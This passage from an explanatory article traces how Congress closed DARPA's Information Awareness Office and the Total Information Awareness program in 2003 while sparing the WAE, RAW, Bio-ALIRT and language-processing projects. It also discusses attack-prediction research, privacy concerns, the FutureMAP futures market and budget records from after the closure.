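StrategyPage, which had reported the 66-action backtest, wrote in *Counter-Terrorism* (2009) that predictive techniques in the United States still lacked data on enough terrorists. It credited similar techniques with helping to disrupt many planned attacks in Europe, where it thought there was more data, but gave no supporting figures.

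Pooling attacks by many groups provides more data. According to Claims Journal's *New Research Uses Patterns to Predict Terrorist Behavior* (2016), Salih Tutun, a doctoral candidate at Binghamton University, used more than 140,000 attacks from 1970 to 2014 to find relationships between features such as the time of an attack and the weapon. StrategyPage's backtest used less than one two-thousandth as many. Even so, the research team did not claim to forecast individual attacks. In an account from Binghamton University, one researcher called predicting terrorist events "a dream" and said the realistic aim was to use patterns to protect an area.

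Krieg and co-authors (2022) tried to predict attacks, which they noted few earlier researchers had attempted. They built models for individual US states and found that the models worked best when trained and evaluated separately for each state. A model's success in predicting an attack did not correlate with the group responsible or the weapon used. The models covered places rather than groups, so the study did not directly test WAE's approach. The results do suggest that narrowing a model by location can help, and they give no sign that some groups are easier to predict than others.

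Much of the practical work assesses risk rather than predicting the next attack. *Danger Zone*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a shift in US counterterrorism toward "risk-based prioritization", which means directing limited resources to the most serious risks. According to the article, methods for measuring those risks remain fragmented in both theory and practice. It proposes a Bayesian framework that starts from analysts' probability estimates, which makes the use of expert judgment explicit.

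## How Congress closed the office and kept the two programs

The fight in Congress over the Information Awareness Office was mainly about privacy and centered on TIA. In his August 2002 speech, Poindexter argued that terrorists preparing an attack have to make transactions, which leave traces that software could find. The same databases would hold the everyday records of millions of people with no connection to terrorism. The Department of Defense Inspector General later warned that once an agency combines records from different sources, police and intelligence officers can use them for purposes unrelated to why they were collected.

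Critics also doubted that the searches would be accurate. In March 2003 the Congressional Research Service worked through a case that it considered optimistic. A database has one million entries, 5,000 of them for terrorists, and the software flags 30 percent of the terrorists and 30 percent of everyone else. Investigators would have to check 300,000 cases to find 1,500 terrorists. The example is pessimistic, since software that flags both groups at the same rate does no better than picking names at random. But the service also reported that experts thought there were hundreds of al-Qaeda members in the United States, not thousands. If the database held 500 terrorists, even software that flagged 90 percent of them and only 1 percent of other people would flag about 22 innocent people for each terrorist.

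WAE could also raise false alarms, but they would be about a foreign group and a region and would not put a particular American under investigation.

The Inspector General's audit, which three senators had requested, was also about privacy. The auditors thought DARPA should have assessed TIA's effect on privacy from the start. DARPA replied that the law did not require this and that it used only artificial data and lawfully collected intelligence. The auditors agreed that there was no firm requirement, and they did not conclude that DARPA had violated anyone's privacy. They reviewed the contracts for TIA's overall architecture and did not assess whether WAE's forecasts worked.

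### The first law and DARPA's report

Congress began by demanding a report on TIA in Public Law 108-7, the omnibus spending act of February 2003. An amendment by Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, gave the Secretary of Defense, the Attorney General and the Director of Central Intelligence 90 days to submit the report jointly, or the program would lose its funding. The report had to cover each project's spending and schedule, the system's likely success in predicting terrorist activity, and its effect on civil liberties. The president could prevent the cutoff by certifying that a report was impracticable and that ending the research would endanger national security.

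Work continued under this law, and by March DARPA had committed $7.4 million of the $10 million available that year for integrating TIA. The Inspector General later wrote that the law stopped all TIA funding until DARPA could prove that the program respected privacy, but the law was milder than that, according to the Congressional Research Service.

A second provision, which mattered more for WAE, required the Defense Department to get specific approval from Congress before it deployed a TIA component or transferred one to another federal agency. The law exempted overseas military operations and foreign intelligence on people who were not "US persons". WAE had been giving models to military and intelligence partners since fiscal 2002. Because the models covered foreign groups, the exemption probably allowed further transfers even if WAE counted as a TIA component.

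The Department of Defense delivered the report on May 20. It treated some of the office's programs as "high-interest", mostly those for searching data or identifying people, and put WAE, RAW and the rest in an appendix titled "Other IAO Programs".

### The futures market

FutureMAP, the plan for prediction markets, was in the same appendix. A contract would pay $1 if a certain event took place, so its price would be an estimate of the event's probability. One of DARPA's sample questions was whether terrorists would attack Israel with biological weapons in the next year. DARPA was paying for two feasibility studies, one to design small markets on failures in US infrastructure, with 15 to 20 invited participants, and the other to design long-running markets for a wide range of traders.

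On July 28, 2003, Wyden and Byron Dorgan, a Democratic senator from North Dakota, drew public attention to the plan. They described it as selling futures on assassinations, coups and military strikes, according to *Wyden, Dorgan Continue Call for Closure of "Terrorism Information Awareness" Program* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2003). DARPA shut FutureMAP down the next day, and by July 31 Poindexter had resigned.

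Wyden then targeted the remaining programs. In Roll Call's *One Defense Program Down, One to Go for Dorgan and Wyden* (2003), he called TIA "an umbrella for 10 programs" that together made up the largest surveillance program in American history. According to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*, he later told a reporter that discovering the betting site had given him another reason to keep pushing to eliminate TIA.

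### Section 8131 and the conferees' statement

House and Senate negotiators, called conferees, settled the matter in the defense appropriations bill for fiscal 2004. They published their agreed text on September 24. The House passed it that day, the Senate passed it 95 to 0 the next day, and it became Public Law 108-87 on September 30. The *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), printed in the Congressional Record, contains section 8131, which covers TIA, and the conferees' explanation of their decisions.

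Subsection (a) bars the government from spending money from this or any other act on TIA. It exempts a program, described in a classified annex, of "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism. Subsection (b) restricts those tools to lawful military operations abroad and to foreign intelligence work that is either wholly overseas or wholly against non-citizens.

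Subsection (c) defines TIA to include the program under either of its names, any successor, and "the individual components of such Program" that DARPA developed. The definition applies regardless of which federal agency provides the funding. DARPA therefore could not close TIA in name and continue its components separately.

Section 8131 does not mention the Information Awareness Office, WAE or RAW. The conferees dealt with them in the statement. They wrote that the office's activities concerned them, without specifying which, and directed that it close immediately. They then named the only projects from the office that DARPA could continue:

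- WAE
- RAW
- Bio-ALIRT, which was meant to detect a covert biological attack early
- a group of programs for processing foreign speech and text, in which the conferees included two translation and speech-interface programs, Babylon and Symphony

The conferees found that WAE and RAW were "not components of TIA for the purposes of section 8131". Without that finding, the section's definition of TIA could have barred DARPA from spending money from any appropriation on either program. DARPA had planned to build WAE's technology into TIA, so a government lawyer could easily have counted WAE as a component.

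Although an explanatory statement is not part of the statute, agencies follow such statements closely, and the Congressional Research Service described the funding intentions that Congress sets out in committee reports as binding. But the conferees wrote only that the projects "may continue", so DARPA remained free to drop them.

The Inspector General blurred these distinctions when summarizing the law, attributing the closure and the exceptions to the act itself and describing the spared projects as "for foreign intelligence". That limit applies to the separate classified program, and the conferees attached no such condition to the spared projects.

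### Were they components of TIA?

The finding is hard to reconcile with what DARPA had told Congress and the public. Poindexter had called WAE essential to the office's modeling, and both he and DARPA, in its budget papers for 2003, had listed it among the programs that TIA would integrate. In the May 2003 report, the department wrote that TIA would receive prototype tools from every phase of WAE and RAW, and that the results of TIA's experiments would guide later versions. According to the Congressional Research Service, DARPA's director counted all of the office's funding as money for TIA programs.

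In December 2003 the Inspector General wrote that three of the four spared projects had initially been part of TIA. The auditors did not name the three. The official lists differ:

| Spared project | DARPA's 2003 budget papers, programs TIA would integrate | May 2003 report, programs that might supply TIA | Inspector General's list of TIA subsystems |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAE | yes | yes | yes |
| RAW | no | yes | yes |
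| Bio-ALIRT | yes, as Bio-Surveillance | yes | yes |
| Speech and text programs | one of them, TIDES | yes, except Babylon and Symphony | yes, except Babylon and Symphony |

The auditors probably meant WAE, RAW and Bio-ALIRT, since their list leaves out Babylon and Symphony. But the list includes the other language programs, so this reading is uncertain. "Initially" might instead refer to the older budget papers, in which case the three would be WAE, Bio-ALIRT and the language project. Both readings include WAE, but only the first includes RAW.

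The conferees' finding makes more sense as a decision about which programs to keep than as a description of how those programs related to TIA. One can reasonably defend the finding, because WAE began before either TIA or the office existed, and a program can supply tools to a larger system without being part of it. But the same argument would apply to Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, a program for finding connections among people and organizations, which the conferees did not keep. It also had its own budget and supplied TIA.

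### Why the conferees spared them

The conferees gave no reasons in their statement. Senator Ron Wyden, who was not speaking for them, offered one the same day. His office wrote in *Congress to Eliminate "Total Information Awareness"* (2003) that the spared programs "are not data-mining initiatives" and described them as training and collaboration programs that help agencies analyze evidence and communicate with one another.

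This fits RAW, which was partly for training, better than WAE. WAE's modelers looked for patterns in records of past behavior, which is data mining, loosely defined. But WAE used different data from the programs that alarmed the public, since a model built on political triggers does not need private citizens' credit card or travel records.

Reporters mostly described the spared projects as harmless. Government Executive wrote that Congress kept technologies "deemed non-controversial". Fox News' *Pentagon Terror Surveillance Project Sharply Trimmed* called them small and uncontroversial. CBS News called them noncontroversial projects "in TIA", although the conferees had just found that they were not part of TIA.

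WAE and RAW plausibly survived because they did not depend on personal records, but that distinction does not explain every program's fate. The conferees kept Bio-ALIRT, which was to search health databases for signs of an outbreak, even though the Congressional Research Service had reported that it raised privacy concerns. FutureMAP needed no personal records and had much the same purpose as WAE, yet it ended within two days of the senators publicizing it. People objected to the idea of traders profiting from an attack, an objection that did not apply to a computer model that estimated the chance of the same attack.

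The May 2003 report suggests a simpler explanation, that the conferees may have largely followed the department's own grouping of the programs. They spared nothing from the "high-interest" group and everything in the "Other IAO Programs" appendix except FutureMAP, which DARPA had already canceled, and Genoa II, the collaboration program for analysts. Genoa II may have been left out because it was more closely tied to TIA, whose managers were to decide which of its tools went into use. It may also have moved to the classified program, which was to include "collaboration tools", but the public text does not identify that program's contents.

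Neither the conferees nor Wyden cited WAE's test results as a reason for keeping it, so its survival does not show that Congress judged the models accurate.

### After September 2003

Before the closure, DARPA had planned to finish WAE in fiscal 2004 and begin RAW the same year. According to its next budget book, published by the Department of Defense (2004) in February, Congress cut $76.6 million from DARPA's 2004 budget for computing and communications research. DARPA attributed the cut to the end of the office's activities in project ST-28, which had included several of the data-search programs. DARPA then terminated the whole project.

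WAE and RAW are harder to follow. In 2003 the Congressional Research Service had listed WAE under a command-and-control project and RAW under a software project. In the February 2004 book, DARPA listed neither program in those places. The programs it did list account for all the money in both projects in 2003 and 2004:

| Project | 2003 total | 2004 total | Left over for an unlisted program |
|---|---|---|---|
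| Command and control (WAE's earlier listing) | 25.661 | 44.408 | 0 |
| Software (RAW's earlier listing) | 41.373 | 43.492 | 0 |

*Millions of US dollars, by fiscal year.*

This is little evidence of when WAE ended. The program was running in 2003, so DARPA must have been paying for it from another project. ST-28 is one possibility, since its title was "Asymmetric Threat". If ST-28 funded WAE, DARPA would have had to move the program or let it end with the project, close to the original schedule.

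The evidence on RAW is slightly stronger because the software project's 2005 money is also fully accounted for, so DARPA did not plan to start RAW under that project in either year. It may have started the program elsewhere or never started it.

The February 2004 book added Predictive Battlespace Awareness, with $5 million for 2004, to the project where WAE had once been listed. The new program was to predict the range of an opponent's future actions, but for enemy forces in battle, forecasting the positions of targets over minutes and areas of influence over hours. It looks like a successor, though DARPA did not connect it to WAE or RAW. DARPA's February 2005 budget sheet again listed Predictive Battlespace Awareness and omitted WAE from the command-and-control project.

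The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), citing the *National Journal*, reports that much of TIA's research moved to a group working mainly for the National Security Agency. Key projects received new names, apparently to hide what they were, and often kept the same contracts. CBS News reported that congressional officials had declined to identify the transferred programs. There was less reason to move and rename WAE and RAW, because Congress had openly allowed them to stay at DARPA.

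The Inspector General's audit of December 2003 is the latest of these documents to name either program. It gives only their planned budgets, so it does not show whether WAE ran through its final year or whether DARPA ever started RAW.
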